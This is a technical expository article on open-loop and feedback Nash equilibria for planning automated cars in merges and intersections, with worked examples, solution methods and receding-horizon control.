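# Open-loop Nash equilibria in driving and their use in receding-horizon control

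## What an open-loop Nash equilibrium means for cars sharing a road

An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a solution concept for dynamic games, in which several players act over time on a shared system. Each player fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start, and the sequences form an equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own. On the road, the players are the drivers and control programs in charge of the cars. Their actions are steering and acceleration, and a sequence usually covers a few seconds.

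Since the late 2010s, engineers have used open-loop Nash equilibria to plan the motion of automated cars where road users must work out among themselves who goes first, such as on ramps, during lane changes and at intersections without signals. The car's controller computes an equilibrium, carries out the first part of its own plan, measures everyone's new position, and then computes a new equilibrium. Whether this produces safe and steady driving depends partly on the assumptions about the other cars built into the equilibrium.

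### Why plan jointly

Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call merging from a ramp a classic setting for two-player games. The merging car has to enter a busy main lane between two other cars before the ramp runs out, and the driver coming up behind in the main lane may or may not yield.

Automated cars conventionally use a predict-then-plan design. One module forecasts where the other cars will go, and a second plans a path around that forecast, which it treats as fixed. Suppose the merging car will reach the end of the ramp 6 metres short of the spacing it needs from the car behind if everyone drives at their preferred speed. It can gain only 4 metres by accelerating hard. If the forecast is that the main-lane car will hold its speed, the planner finds no acceptable path. The merging car then brakes and waits, even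 though the other driver would readily have slowed to give it a few more metres.

Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" or "freezing robot" problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a thesis on robots among pedestrians, argues that better forecasts of individuals do not solve it. Uncertainty about each person grows with time until the possible positions fill the room, but even a planner that knows each person's path exactly will freeze, or take a large detour, when people walk shoulder to shoulder and the forecast leaves no gap between them. Pedestrians get through because they adapt to one another and make room together. In a study of 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative planner.

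The same failure occurs in highway traffic. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021), which introduces a game solver of that name, reports that a predict-then-plan car froze in most runs of a simulated merge. The baseline forecast was crude (straight lines at constant speed), so the result is weak evidence of how a good forecaster would have done. Trautman's argument is stronger because it applies to any forecast that leaves out the effect of the robot's own plan.

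That argument justifies a joint model, which computes the forecast and the plan together, but the model need not be a game. Trautman's own remedy is a probability distribution over everybody's paths at once. A game adds a reason for each car's behaviour, since a car makes room when doing so is its best option under its own cost function.

### Setting up the game

A dynamic game starts from a joint state $x_k$, a list of numbers that describes all the cars at time step $k$. Le Cleac'h and colleagues use four numbers per car (two for position, one for heading, one for speed), so three cars make a state of twelve numbers. At every step each car $i$ also has an input $u_k^i$, in their case a turning rate and an acceleration. The motion model

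$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k^1, \dots, u_k^M)$$

turns the current state and the inputs of all $M$ cars into the next state. The number of steps, $N$, is the horizon. In driving work it covers anything from about one second to six. Car $i$'s inputs, strung together over the horizon, make up its sequence $U^i = (u_0^i, \dots, u_{N-1}^i)$, and $U^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's sequences.

Each car has its own cost $J^i$, which adds up whatever its driver or designer wants to avoid. A typical cost penalises hard steering and braking, distance from the car's destination, and closeness to other cars. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) adds a term meant to reward overtaking or staying ahead in a merging problem with eight cars. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes personal costs, such as discomfort,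 which depend on one car's path alone, from joint costs, such as proximity, which depend on the paths of several cars. The cars' costs differ but are not exactly opposed. In a merge, both drivers can gain by avoiding a standoff, so *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects the older zero-sum models, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

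Last come the constraints. If a circle of radius $r$ encloses each car and $p_k^i$ is the centre of car $i$'s circle at step $k$, then two cars stay clear of each other when

$$(2r)^2 - \lVert p_k^i - p_k^j \rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

Similar inequalities keep the cars on the road. Let $C \le 0$ stand for the whole collection. Car $i$ then faces the problem

$$\min_{U^i} \; J^i(x_0; U^i, U^{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_0; U^i, U^{-i}) \le 0 ,$$

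where the motion model has already converted the initial state and the inputs into paths. Car $i$ looks for its own cheapest sequence that respects the constraints, while the other cars' sequences stay as they are. There are $M$ such problems, and each contains the answers to the others. An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a set of sequences $U^{1*}, \dots, U^{M*}$ that solves all of them at once:

$$J^i(x_0; U^{i*}, U^{-i*}) \le J^i(x_0; U^i, U^{-i*})$$

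for every car $i$ and every alternative $U^i$ that satisfies the constraints alongside $U^{-i*}$. In words, hold everyone else's plan still, let one car search through all the plans open to it, and it finds nothing cheaper than the plan it has.

The ramp example shows this if a single number replaces each sequence. Suppose the main-lane car drops back by $a$ metres and the merging car gains $b$ metres, with $a + b \ge 6$ for safety and $b \le 4$ because of the engine. If the main-lane car's cost is $a^2$ and the merging car's is $2b^2$, then $a = 4$, $b = 2$ is an equilibrium, because neither car can adjust less without breaking the spacing rule, and adjusting more would raise its cost. The merge that predict-then-plan ruled out is now possible, because the forecast that the other car will ease off and the plan to enter the gap support each other.

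### What each car knows, and when

"Open-loop" describes the information available to the players. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the term to mean that all players observe the initial state and then choose their whole input sequences in a single act. After that, the input at step $k$ depends only on the time. The game is therefore equivalent to a one-shot game like rock-paper-scissors, but with infinitely many options, each of which is an entire sequence of inputs.

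In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player instead chooses a rule that maps the current state to an input, and each rule must be a best response to the others from every state and time onward. Much of the driving literature calls this "closed-loop". Open-loop and feedback equilibria produce the same path when there is only one car and no disturbances. Rowold and colleagues point out that with two or more cars whose interests are not exactly opposed, the paths generally differ even when nothing unforeseen happens.

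Open-loop and feedback games differ in what a car assumes the others will do if it changes its plan. Suppose a merging car considers edging towards the main lane a little earlier. In the feedback game, the other car follows a rule that responds to the new position, so it brakes, which may make edging over worthwhile. In the open-loop game, the other car's input sequence stays fixed, so edging over risks a collision without making the other car give way. Now suppose each car's motion depends only on its own inputs, and car $i$'s cost includes a term that depends only on where the other cars are, as it would for a racing driver who wants to hold a rival back. This term can give car $i$ a reason to block its rival in a feedback game, but it has no effect on car $i$'s choice in an open-loop game, because nothing car $i$ does can change the input sequences that determine the term.

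An open-loop Nash equilibrium adjusts the forecast of the other cars to the planning car's own plan, which predict-then-plan does not do. Papers on open-loop planning often say that their method captures the "reactive" nature of other drivers, but the equilibrium does not model how those drivers would respond if the car departed from its plan. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, says that feedback games describe automated driving more accurately, but that researchers often prefer open-loop solutions because they are simpler.

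### Leaders and followers

The main alternative to a Nash game in this field is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader picks a strategy first and a follower chooses the best response to it. Several planners for automated cars treat the car as the leader and the human as the follower. This lets the planner account for the car's influence on the human, but the open-loop version has a serious flaw.

Suppose the merging car leads in the ramp example. It chooses $b = 0$, which takes no effort, and the main-lane car drops back the full 6 metres because it has no other safe response once the leader has committed. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that, in general, when each car's cost depends only on its own motion, an open-loop leader can ignore the collision constraints and the follower has to avoid the collision. The conference version of their paper gives the example of an intersection where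 a slow car, as leader, cuts in front of a fast one. In the Nash solution for the same intersection, the fast car crosses first.

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object to planners that assume a human driver will make the best response to each candidate path, because the human would have to observe, or predict exactly, a path that exists only inside the other car's computer. In one of their simulations where this assumption fails, the automated car starts behind a human-driven car in the next lane and wants to merge in front of it. Using such a planner, the automated car cut across before it had finished overtaking, and the two collided. They then removed the term for the car's influence on the human and let the planner alternate between finding the best path for one car and the best path for the other. If this procedure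 converges, the result is a local open-loop Nash equilibrium, computed here over half a second with an estimate of the longer-term outcome added at the end. With this planner, the car finished overtaking before it merged. These were a handful of case studies against a simulated driver, so they show that the aggressive failure can happen but not how common it is.

Fisac and colleagues kept the automated car's influence on the human in the longer-range part of their planner. They modeled that part as a feedback game, in which the human responds at each step to the automated car's current action instead of to a plan several seconds long.

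### Who makes room for whom

The classical definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player's options don't depend on what the others choose. This assumption fails for cars, because two cars cannot occupy the same place at the same time, so the paths open to one depend on the path the other takes. A Nash equilibrium under such shared constraints is called a generalized Nash equilibrium, and nearly every equilibrium with hard collision constraints in the driving literature is of this kind.

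An awkward consequence of the generalization is that it requires the cars to make room without determining how much each one contributes. On the ramp, the plan $a = 4$, $b = 2$ was an equilibrium, but so are $a = 6$, $b = 0$ and $a = 2$, $b = 4$. Any split that adds up to 6 metres is an equilibrium, provided it is within the limit of the merging car's engine. Each car has to make up whatever part of the 6 metres the other doesn't, and neither can do better by changing its plan alone.

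Lagrange multipliers make the ambiguity precise. A multiplier is a price on a constraint: roughly, how much a car's cost would fall if the required spacing shrank by a metre. At a generalized equilibrium each car satisfies its own first-order condition,

$$\nabla_{U^i} J^i + (\nabla_{U^i} C)^{\top} \lambda^i = 0 ,$$

with its own non-negative prices $\lambda^i$, which are zero wherever the constraint has slack. Two cars that meet at one collision constraint thus bring two unknown prices to a single equation, and one degree of freedom remains. Le Cleac'h and colleagues traced these leftover degrees of freedom in a three-car example with 17 active constraints and found 17 directions in which, to first order, the solution could drift and remain an equilibrium. Two of the directions accounted for most of the variation in the paths, and each favoured one car at the expense of the others.

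A variational equilibrium removes this freedom by requiring all the cars to put the same price on each shared constraint, $\lambda^1 = \dots = \lambda^M$. On the ramp the main-lane car's price is its marginal cost $2a$ and the merging car's is $4b$. Equal prices give $a = 2b$, hence $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, and the car that can move more cheaply moves further. The name comes from an equivalent condition, the variational inequality

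$$\langle F(U^*), \, U - U^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every jointly feasible } U ,$$

where $F$ stacks up the gradient of each car's cost with respect to its own inputs. Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico (2026), in *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games*, use this form for lines of cars and for intersections. Their games are linear-quadratic, meaning that the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic, and this makes $F$ a linear function plus a constant. If the game is also strongly monotone (each car's influence on its own marginal cost outweighs the cross-effects by enough), exactly one variational equilibrium exists.

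Le Cleac'h and colleagues' solver starts with equal Lagrange multipliers and updates them identically, so whenever it converges it finds an equilibrium of this type. They call it "normalized" and suggest reading the equal multipliers as a notion of fairness. That reading depends on the units of cost. Doubling the main-lane car's cost function doesn't change its preferences, since it still ranks all plans in the same order, but its multiplier becomes $4a$ and the variational equilibrium moves from a split of 4 and 2 metres to 3 and 3. Equal multipliers are fair only if one unit of cost means the same thing for both cars, and a designer who has guessed other drivers' costs can't be sure that it does.

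### Several equilibria, some better than others

Equal multipliers on the cars' shared collision-avoidance constraints determine how much each car gives way once the order of the cars is clear, but not the order itself. The merging car can go ahead of the main-lane car or behind it, and both may be equilibria with no continuous path of equilibria between them. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues started their solver from 20 random sets of paths in a two-car merge, it reached two different solutions, one with each car going first. The solver usually reaches the solution closer to its initial guess. Zanardi and colleagues consider this choice of who goes first the hard part of interactive driving.

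Nor need an equilibrium be good for the cars as a group. Zanardi and colleagues measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any set of plans could achieve:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\text{equilibria}} \sum_i J^i}{\min_{\text{all plans}} \sum_i J^i} .$$

On the ramp the best total is 24, at the 4-and-2 split. The two extreme equilibria cost 36 each, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. (The variational equilibrium happens to coincide with the group optimum here because each car's cost depends only on its own move. With proximity costs or rewards for being ahead, the two can come apart.)

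Zanardi and colleagues prove upper limits on this ratio for a broad class of driving games. The limits depend on how much weight drivers give to personal costs relative to proximity, and on how sharply the proximity cost rises with the number of cars nearby. The equilibria they computed in simulation were efficient and well within the limits, which is some evidence that selfish planning can work well. But the proofs assume that the cars affect one another only through distance and choose from a finite set of paths.

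### The receding-horizon loop

No one proposes to drive for long on a plan fixed in advance. The standard practice is a receding-horizon game, also known as game-theoretic model predictive control, which repeats a short cycle:

1. Measure the positions, headings and speeds of the nearby cars, and take them as the new initial state $x_0$.
2. Solve the game from $x_0$ over the horizon, which yields a sequence for every car.
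3. Apply the first input, or the first few, of one's own sequence.
4. Drop the rest of the plan, or keep it as a first guess for the next solution, and return to step 1.

The time between solutions varies widely. Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico compute a new equilibrium for a line of cars every tenth of a second. In *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026), the cars plan six seconds ahead, follow the plan for two seconds, and then plan again, until the automated car reaches the centre of its target lane.

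The loop makes the driving responsive, since the next measurement captures it when a car brakes unexpectedly. The result is still not a feedback Nash equilibrium, because each solution treats the sequences as fixed to the end of the horizon, even though they will be replaced moments later.

### One car predicting, or all cars coordinating

The same equations serve two different purposes. In the first, a single automated car computes plans for everyone, executes its own, and uses the rest as predictions. Le Cleac'h and colleagues frame their driving problem this way. The equilibrium is then a hypothesis about what other people will do, and it can be wrong because they want something other than what the car assumes or because they do not choose their actions this way. The car also needs their cost functions. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume it has a fairly good estimate of these and suggest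 that it could, in principle, infer them from observed driving.

In the second use every car runs the solver. In Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico's line of cars, the leading car tracks a set speed, and each of the others matches the speed of the car ahead and keeps its distance. The designer writes all the cost functions, so no car has to guess what the others are trying to do. The cars can still settle on different equilibria, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues made this happen by giving two cars very different first guesses. In one run each car began with a plan to let the other go first, and the two agreed 0.2 seconds later, after solving again. A rule from outside the game can prevent the problem. In Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico's intersection, 15 cars cross in order of arrival, so they use the game only to settle their speeds and spacing.

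A simulation in which every car follows the solver tests the second use. It is only weak evidence for the first, where an automated car would have to predict what other cars do, because the simulated cars already behave as the solver predicts.

### Origins

The mathematics is much older than its use in driving. Early work on differential games, the continuous-time form of dynamic games, dealt largely with pursuit and evasion, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, dropped the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. When players' interests partly overlap, it is not obvious what should count as a solution. They compared Nash equilibrium with minimax play, which guards against the worst the others could do, and with the set of outcomes that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. In the same year, they also used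 small multistage games to show that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria can differ. Economists later adopted the open-loop equilibrium as a benchmark for problems such as how countries coordinate economic policy. Basar and Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, first published in 1982, became the standard treatment, and driving papers still take their definitions of open-loop and feedback play from it.

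Researchers began applying dynamic games to driving in the second half of the 2010s. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues published a planner that treated the human driver as a follower. In 2018, Dreves and Gerdts formulated the control of automated cars as a generalized Nash problem. The same year, Fisac and colleagues combined a feedback game with short-range planning, but only for two cars, because the computation for their feedback game grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published iLQGames in 2019, a solver fast enough to run while the car is moving, and ALGAMES came soon after with hard collision constraints. By 2026, highway merging was a standard benchmark, and *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* reported a solution with eight vehicles.

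## Why open-loop equilibria are easier to compute than feedback equilibria

An open-loop plan is a list of numbers, whereas a feedback rule must supply an input for every state the cars could get into, including states they will never reach. Constrained optimisation has well-tested methods for finding such a list. For feedback rules, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, found no well-developed numerical routines outside simple cases. The feedback game in Fisac and colleagues' planner was limited to two cars, while open-loop solvers have since handled eight.

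### Turning many steps into one

Start from the measured state $x_0$ and substitute the motion model into itself:

$$x_1 = f(x_0, u_0), \qquad x_2 = f(f(x_0, u_0), u_1), \qquad \dots$$

Here $u_k$ stands for all the cars' inputs at step $k$. After $N$ substitutions, the future states, the costs and the constraints are all functions of $x_0$ and the inputs. This leaves a game in which each car $i$ moves once, by picking the vector $U^i$. Di and Lamperski (2020), in *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, call this the static form of the dynamic game and note that it has the same local open-loop equilibria.

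The one-shot game is large but manageable. With three cars, two inputs per car and a horizon of 30 steps, it has 180 unknown input values. This number grows in proportion to the number of cars and the length of the horizon.

Each car now faces an ordinary constrained optimisation problem, with the other cars' sequences as fixed data. The standard first-order test for a solution is the set of Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

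$$\nabla_{U^i} J^i + (\nabla_{U^i} C)^{\top} \lambda^i = 0, \qquad C \le 0, \qquad \lambda^i \ge 0, \qquad (\lambda^i)^{\top} C = 0 .$$

The first is the condition with multipliers $\lambda^i$ from the discussion of who makes room for whom. The others require the plan to respect the constraints and allow a nonzero multiplier only on constraints that hold with equality. At an equilibrium, all the cars' conditions hold at the same point $U^*$, so a solver can combine the $M$ sets of conditions into one system of equations and inequalities. Car $i$'s conditions contain car $j$'s inputs, but nothing about how car $j$ would respond to a change in car $i$'s plan.

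If the constraints are convex and each shared constraint has the same Lagrange multiplier for every car, the stacked system is equivalent to the variational inequality given earlier, $\langle F(U^*), U - U^* \rangle \ge 0$ for every jointly feasible $U$, where $F$ stacks the cars' cost gradients.

One of Di and Lamperski's methods for solving it repeats two simple operations. Every car takes a small step down its own cost gradient, and then the solver moves the combined plan to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If $F$ is strongly monotone and does not change too abruptly, and the steps are small enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

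Although the substitution removed the time structure from the formulation, algorithms can still use that structure to reduce computation. Computing the gradients naively takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the horizon, and for naive second-order methods the number grows with the cube. Di and Lamperski compute the gradients in a single sweep from the last step back to the first, so the number of operations grows only linearly with the horizon.

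For linear-quadratic games with linear inequality constraints, *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games* (Mohapatra and Reddy, 2023) reduces the necessary conditions further, to a linear complementarity problem. The unknowns in this standard problem are the constraints' Lagrange multipliers, and each multiplier must be zero unless its constraint is tight. A linear formula then gives the cars' inputs from the multipliers. The paper also gives convexity conditions under which a solution is guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

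### What a feedback equilibrium requires

A feedback equilibrium has to be optimal from every state and time onward, so the textbook method works backward. At the last decision, for each state $x$ the cars might be in, it finds the equilibrium of a one-step game and records each car's input $\pi^i(x)$ and resulting cost $V^i(x)$. One step earlier, each car adds the recorded cost to what it pays now:

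$$V_k^i(x) = \min_{u^i} \Big[ \ell^i\big(x, u^i, \pi_k^{-i}(x)\big) + V_{k+1}^i\big(f(x, u^i, \pi_k^{-i}(x))\big) \Big],$$

where $\ell^i$ is car $i$'s cost for a single step and $\pi_k^{-i}$ stands for the other cars' rules. The minimisations of all the cars must hold together, so every step is an equilibrium problem that contains the solutions of all later ones.

In general, $V$ has no formula, so a computer has to tabulate it on a grid of states. If four numbers describe each car, three cars have a twelve-dimensional state. With 20 grid values per number, the grid has about $4 \times 10^{15}$ points, and the computer has to solve a game at each point for every time step. Adding a fourth car multiplies the number of points by 160,000.

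Laine and colleagues avoid the grid by looking for a single path and asking what conditions a feedback equilibrium imposes along it. Let $p_k^i$ be the rate at which car $i$'s remaining cost rises with the state at step $k$. In an open-loop equilibrium without constraints, it obeys

$$p_k^i = \nabla_x \ell^i + (\nabla_x f)^{\top} p_{k+1}^i ,$$

and in a feedback equilibrium there is one more term:

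$$p_k^i = \nabla_x \ell^i + (\nabla_x f)^{\top} p_{k+1}^i + (\nabla_x \pi_k^{-i})^{\top} \psi_k^i .$$

The factor $\nabla_x \pi_k^{-i}$ is the slope of the other cars' rules, or how strongly those cars react to a change in the state, and $\psi_k^i$ is the rate at which their inputs change car $i$'s cost. The product is therefore the rate at which a change in the state changes car $i$'s cost through the other cars' reactions.

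This term makes the computation much harder. The rules at step $k$ depend on the slopes of the rules at later steps, so finding the slope of a rule at step $k$ requires the second derivatives of the later rules. One step further back, the calculation requires third derivatives, and a horizon of $N$ steps requires derivatives of order $N$. Laine and colleagues conclude that an exact solution is "simply intractable" for non-trivial games.

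As a remedy, they set the higher derivatives of the later rules to zero and call the result a quasi-equilibrium. They use it on a driving example but warn that the approximation errors compound from the last step back to the first, so the path may differ considerably from the true feedback equilibrium. A planner described as computing feedback equilibria for realistic cars is therefore probably computing an approximation of unknown quality.

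*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) represents open-loop and feedback equilibria as networks, with one node for each car's decision problem at each time step. In the open-loop network, each car's node links only to that car's node at the next step. The feedback network adds links from each car's node to the other cars' nodes at the next step.

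### Two cars closing a gap

A small example shows both calculations in full. Two cars drive in line, and $x$ is the error in the gap between them. Each can help to remove it, the front car by speeding up and the rear car by slowing down. The error starts at $x(0) = 1$ and changes over two steps according to

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u_1(k) + u_2(k) .$$

Car $i$ pays $x(1)^2 + x(2)^2 + u_i(0)^2 + u_i(1)^2$. Both cars dislike the error, and each dislikes its own effort.

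**Open-loop.** Car 1 treats $u_2(0)$ and $u_2(1)$ as fixed numbers. Its first input changes both later errors and its second input changes only the last one, so setting the derivatives of its cost to zero gives

$$u_1(0) = -\big(x(1) + x(2)\big), \qquad u_1(1) = -x(2) .$$

Car 2's conditions are the same with the labels exchanged. Writing out the errors in terms of the inputs turns the four conditions into one linear system:

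$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_1(0) \\ u_1(1) \\ u_2(0) \\ u_2(1) \end{pmatrix} = - \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix is positive definite, so the game is strongly monotone and has exactly one solution. Because the two cars act alike, we can find it by hand. The second step gives $x(2) = x(1) - 2x(2)$, so $x(2) = x(1)/3$. The first step gives $x(1) = 1 - 2\big(x(1) + x(1)/3\big)$, so $x(1) = 3/11$. Each car's input is $-4/11$ at the first step and $-1/11$ at the second. Each car's objective value is $(9 + 1 + 16 + 1)/121 = 27/121$.

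**Feedback.** Begin with the second step, for an arbitrary $x(1)$. The condition $u_i(1) = -x(2)$ still holds, because nobody reacts to the last move, and it again gives $x(2) = x(1)/3$. This time the result is a rule:

$$u_i(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3} x(1) .$$

Each car's cost from the second step is $x(2)^2 + u_i(1)^2 = \tfrac{2}{9} x(1)^2$. At the first step, car $i$ therefore minimises

$$x(1)^2 + \tfrac{2}{9} x(1)^2 + u_i(0)^2 ,$$

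which gives $u_i(0) = -\tfrac{11}{9} x(1)$. Substituting this for both cars gives $x(1) = 1 - \tfrac{22}{9} x(1)$, so $x(1) = 9/31$. The first inputs are $-11/31$ and the second inputs $-3/31$, and each car pays $(81 + 9 + 121 + 9)/961 = 220/961$.

| | First inputs | $x(1)$ | Second inputs | $x(2)$ | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop equilibrium | −4/11 | 3/11 | −1/11 | 1/11 | 0.223 |
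| Feedback equilibrium | −11/31 | 9/31 | −3/31 | 3/31 | 0.229 |
| Lowest total cost | −12/29 | 5/29 | −2/29 | 1/29 | 0.207 |

Under feedback, each car corrects less at first (0.355 instead of 0.364) because the other will help to correct whatever remains. If car 1 leaves one more unit of error after the first step, car 2 will remove a third of it. In the open-loop game, car 2's second input is $-1/11$ whatever car 1 does, so car 1 has less reason to leave an error. Both cars' costs are higher under feedback as a result. The extra term in Laine and colleagues' conditions measures this effect. The other car's rule has slope $-1/3$, and car $i$'s cost changes at the rate $2x(2)$ per unit of the other car's input. Their product, $-\tfrac{2}{9}x(1)$, reduces the marginal cost of leaving an error from $\tfrac{24}{9}x(1)$ to $\tfrac{22}{9}x(1)$.

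### Linear-quadratic games are tractable either way

The feedback calculation for the gap game was hardly longer than the open-loop one because the game is linear-quadratic. In such games without inequality constraints, the feedback rules are linear, apart from a possible constant. Their slopes do not vary with the state, so the chain of derivatives stops at the first. The costs $V^i$ are quadratic, so a few matrices can represent them instead of a grid.

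*Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which works backward through the coupled Riccati equations and solves one set of linear equations per step. The coupled equations extend the recursion used for a single controller to several players. Laine and colleagues handle linear equality constraints in a similar way. In both methods, computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

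Benenati and Grammatico (2026), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, observe that the unconstrained open-loop equilibrium coincides with a linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook optimal controller for one decision-maker, in an enlarged state space. This shortcut gives an explicit formula for the cost incurred after a given step.

Open-loop equilibria are easier to compute than feedback equilibria mainly when the game has nonlinear motion, non-quadratic costs or inequality constraints. Driving games have all three. For example, a car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and cars must not overlap. Even when feedback equilibria are tractable, they may not be unique. *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* (Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam, 2024) studies games with a single state variable and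 an infinite horizon, and even these can have several feedback equilibria.

### Constraints that switch on and off

Inequality constraints make feedback equilibria especially hard to compute, even when the game is otherwise linear-quadratic. If neither car in the gap example can make a second correction larger than $3/32$ (about 0.094), the open-loop equilibrium is unaffected, since its second corrections are only $1/11$ (about 0.091). It also remains the only open-loop equilibrium, because the constraint is convex and the game is still strongly monotone.

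The feedback equilibrium has to change because its second inputs of $3/31$, about 0.097, exceed the limit of $3/32$. In the second step, each car now removes a third of the error up to $x(1) = 9/32$ and applies its maximum input beyond that point. The marginal cost of leaving an error jumps at $9/32$ because the other car does not respond to any additional error. Both cars then find it best to bring the error to exactly $9/32$, so their first corrections must sum to $23/32$, but the split is not unique. One car can contribute $12/32$ and the other $11/32$, or the reverse, and these two splits and any between them are feedback equilibria. At either extreme, the car that corrects less has a cost of 0.215 and the other has a cost of 0.237. The limit therefore turns a unique feedback equilibrium into a continuum, even though the open-loop equilibrium never reaches the limit.

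Laine and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming strict complementarity, which means that every inequality constraint that holds with equality has a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier. They need this assumption because their conditions use the slope of the rule, which does not exist at the kink, where the multiplier is zero.

Even under that assumption, the solver must find which constraints hold with equality. Their method guesses a set, solves the game as if those constraints were equalities, and corrects the guess. If the step runs into another constraint, the method adds it to the set. If a constraint's Lagrange multiplier is negative, the method drops that constraint. In ordinary convex quadratic optimisation, dropping a constraint lets the next step move away from it. In the feedback game, the next step may run straight into the same constraint again and make no progress. The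 method then tries to drop a different constraint, and reports failure if none is available.

### When the two concepts agree, and how far they can differ

With one player and no disturbances, the extra term vanishes because nobody else reacts, and the open-loop and feedback equilibria give the same path. The paths also match if each car's motion and cost depend only on that car and no constraint links the cars, but then the cars do not interact.

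In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's cost is the other's gain. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025) prove in *More Information is Not Always Better* that every local feedback equilibrium of such a game satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. Their proof shows that $\psi_k^i$ is zero at every step. The opponent has chosen its input so that a small change would have no first-order effect on its own cost. Because the game is zero-sum, the change would have no first-order effect on player $i$'s cost either, so player $i$ gains nothing to first order from the opponent's reaction. The result covers nonlinear motion and non-convex costs, and it extends to limits on the players' inputs under strict complementarity. A feedback equilibrium that also passes a second-order test is a local open-loop equilibrium.

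A race between two cars for a single prize might be close to zero-sum, but merging is not, since both cars lose from a standoff. For games that are not zero-sum, *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theoretical result. It covers linear-quadratic games in which each player's inputs affect only its own state, but its cost may depend on everyone's states, which is a reasonable first model of traffic. Under certain structural conditions, the open-loop equilibrium of such a game solves the feedback equations for a second game with altered costs. Comparing the cost matrices of the two games then gives conditions under which the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide, and an upper bound on the difference when they do not. The bound depends on how strongly each player's cost depends on the other players' states.

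In the gap example, the first inputs under the open-loop and feedback equilibria get closer as the coupling between the cars weakens. The coupling can be varied by splitting the error into two parts, $x = s_1 + s_2$, each starting at $1/2$ and moved only by its own car, and penalizing car $i$ by $(s_i + \theta s_j)^2$ at each step instead of $x^2$. The first inputs differ by 2.4% when $\theta = 1$, which is the original game, by 0.6% when $\theta = 1/2$, and not at all when $\theta = 0$.

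These differences are small because the horizon is short and both cars have the same objective. Chiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the paths diverged greatly. A large divergence seems likely when a racing driver wants to hold a rival back, since that driver's objective depends heavily on the rival's position. The theoretical bound applies only to linear-quadratic games without inequality constraints, so it does not cover the hard collision constraints that couple the cars in most driving models.

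A better model of reactions does not necessarily produce better outcomes. In *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, Başar and Zhu (2011) define the price of information as the worst equilibrium cost under one information structure divided by the worst equilibrium cost under another. For a class of linear-quadratic games with a single state variable and many players, they show that the price of information between feedback and open-loop play lies between $\sqrt{2}/2$ (about 0.71) and $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Observing the state can therefore lower or raise costs. In the gap example, each car's cost is 2.6% higher under feedback play than under open-loop play. When all players share one objective, extra information cannot make the outcome worse.

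A low equilibrium cost is a reason to choose open-loop play only if a designer controls all the cars. If the equilibrium is used to predict human drivers, the equilibrium concept that describes their behavior is more useful, even if it results in higher costs for everyone.

### When the equilibrium is a joint optimum

Many driving models have a structure that makes the open-loop game easier still. Suppose each car's cost depends only on its own motion, and the cars affect one another only through shared collision constraints on which they all put the same price $\lambda$. Car $i$'s first-order condition is then

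$$\nabla J^i(U^i) + (\nabla_{U^i} C)^{\top} \lambda = 0 .$$

Stack these conditions for all the cars, and the result is

$$\nabla \Big( \sum_i J^i(U^i) \Big) + (\nabla C)^{\top} \lambda = 0 ,$$

because differentiating the sum with respect to $U^i$ leaves only car $i$'s own cost. Together with the remaining KKT conditions, this is the first-order test for minimising the sum of everyone's costs subject to the collision constraints. The game has turned into one ordinary optimisation problem. This is why the 4-and-2 split on the ramp was both the variational equilibrium and the group optimum.

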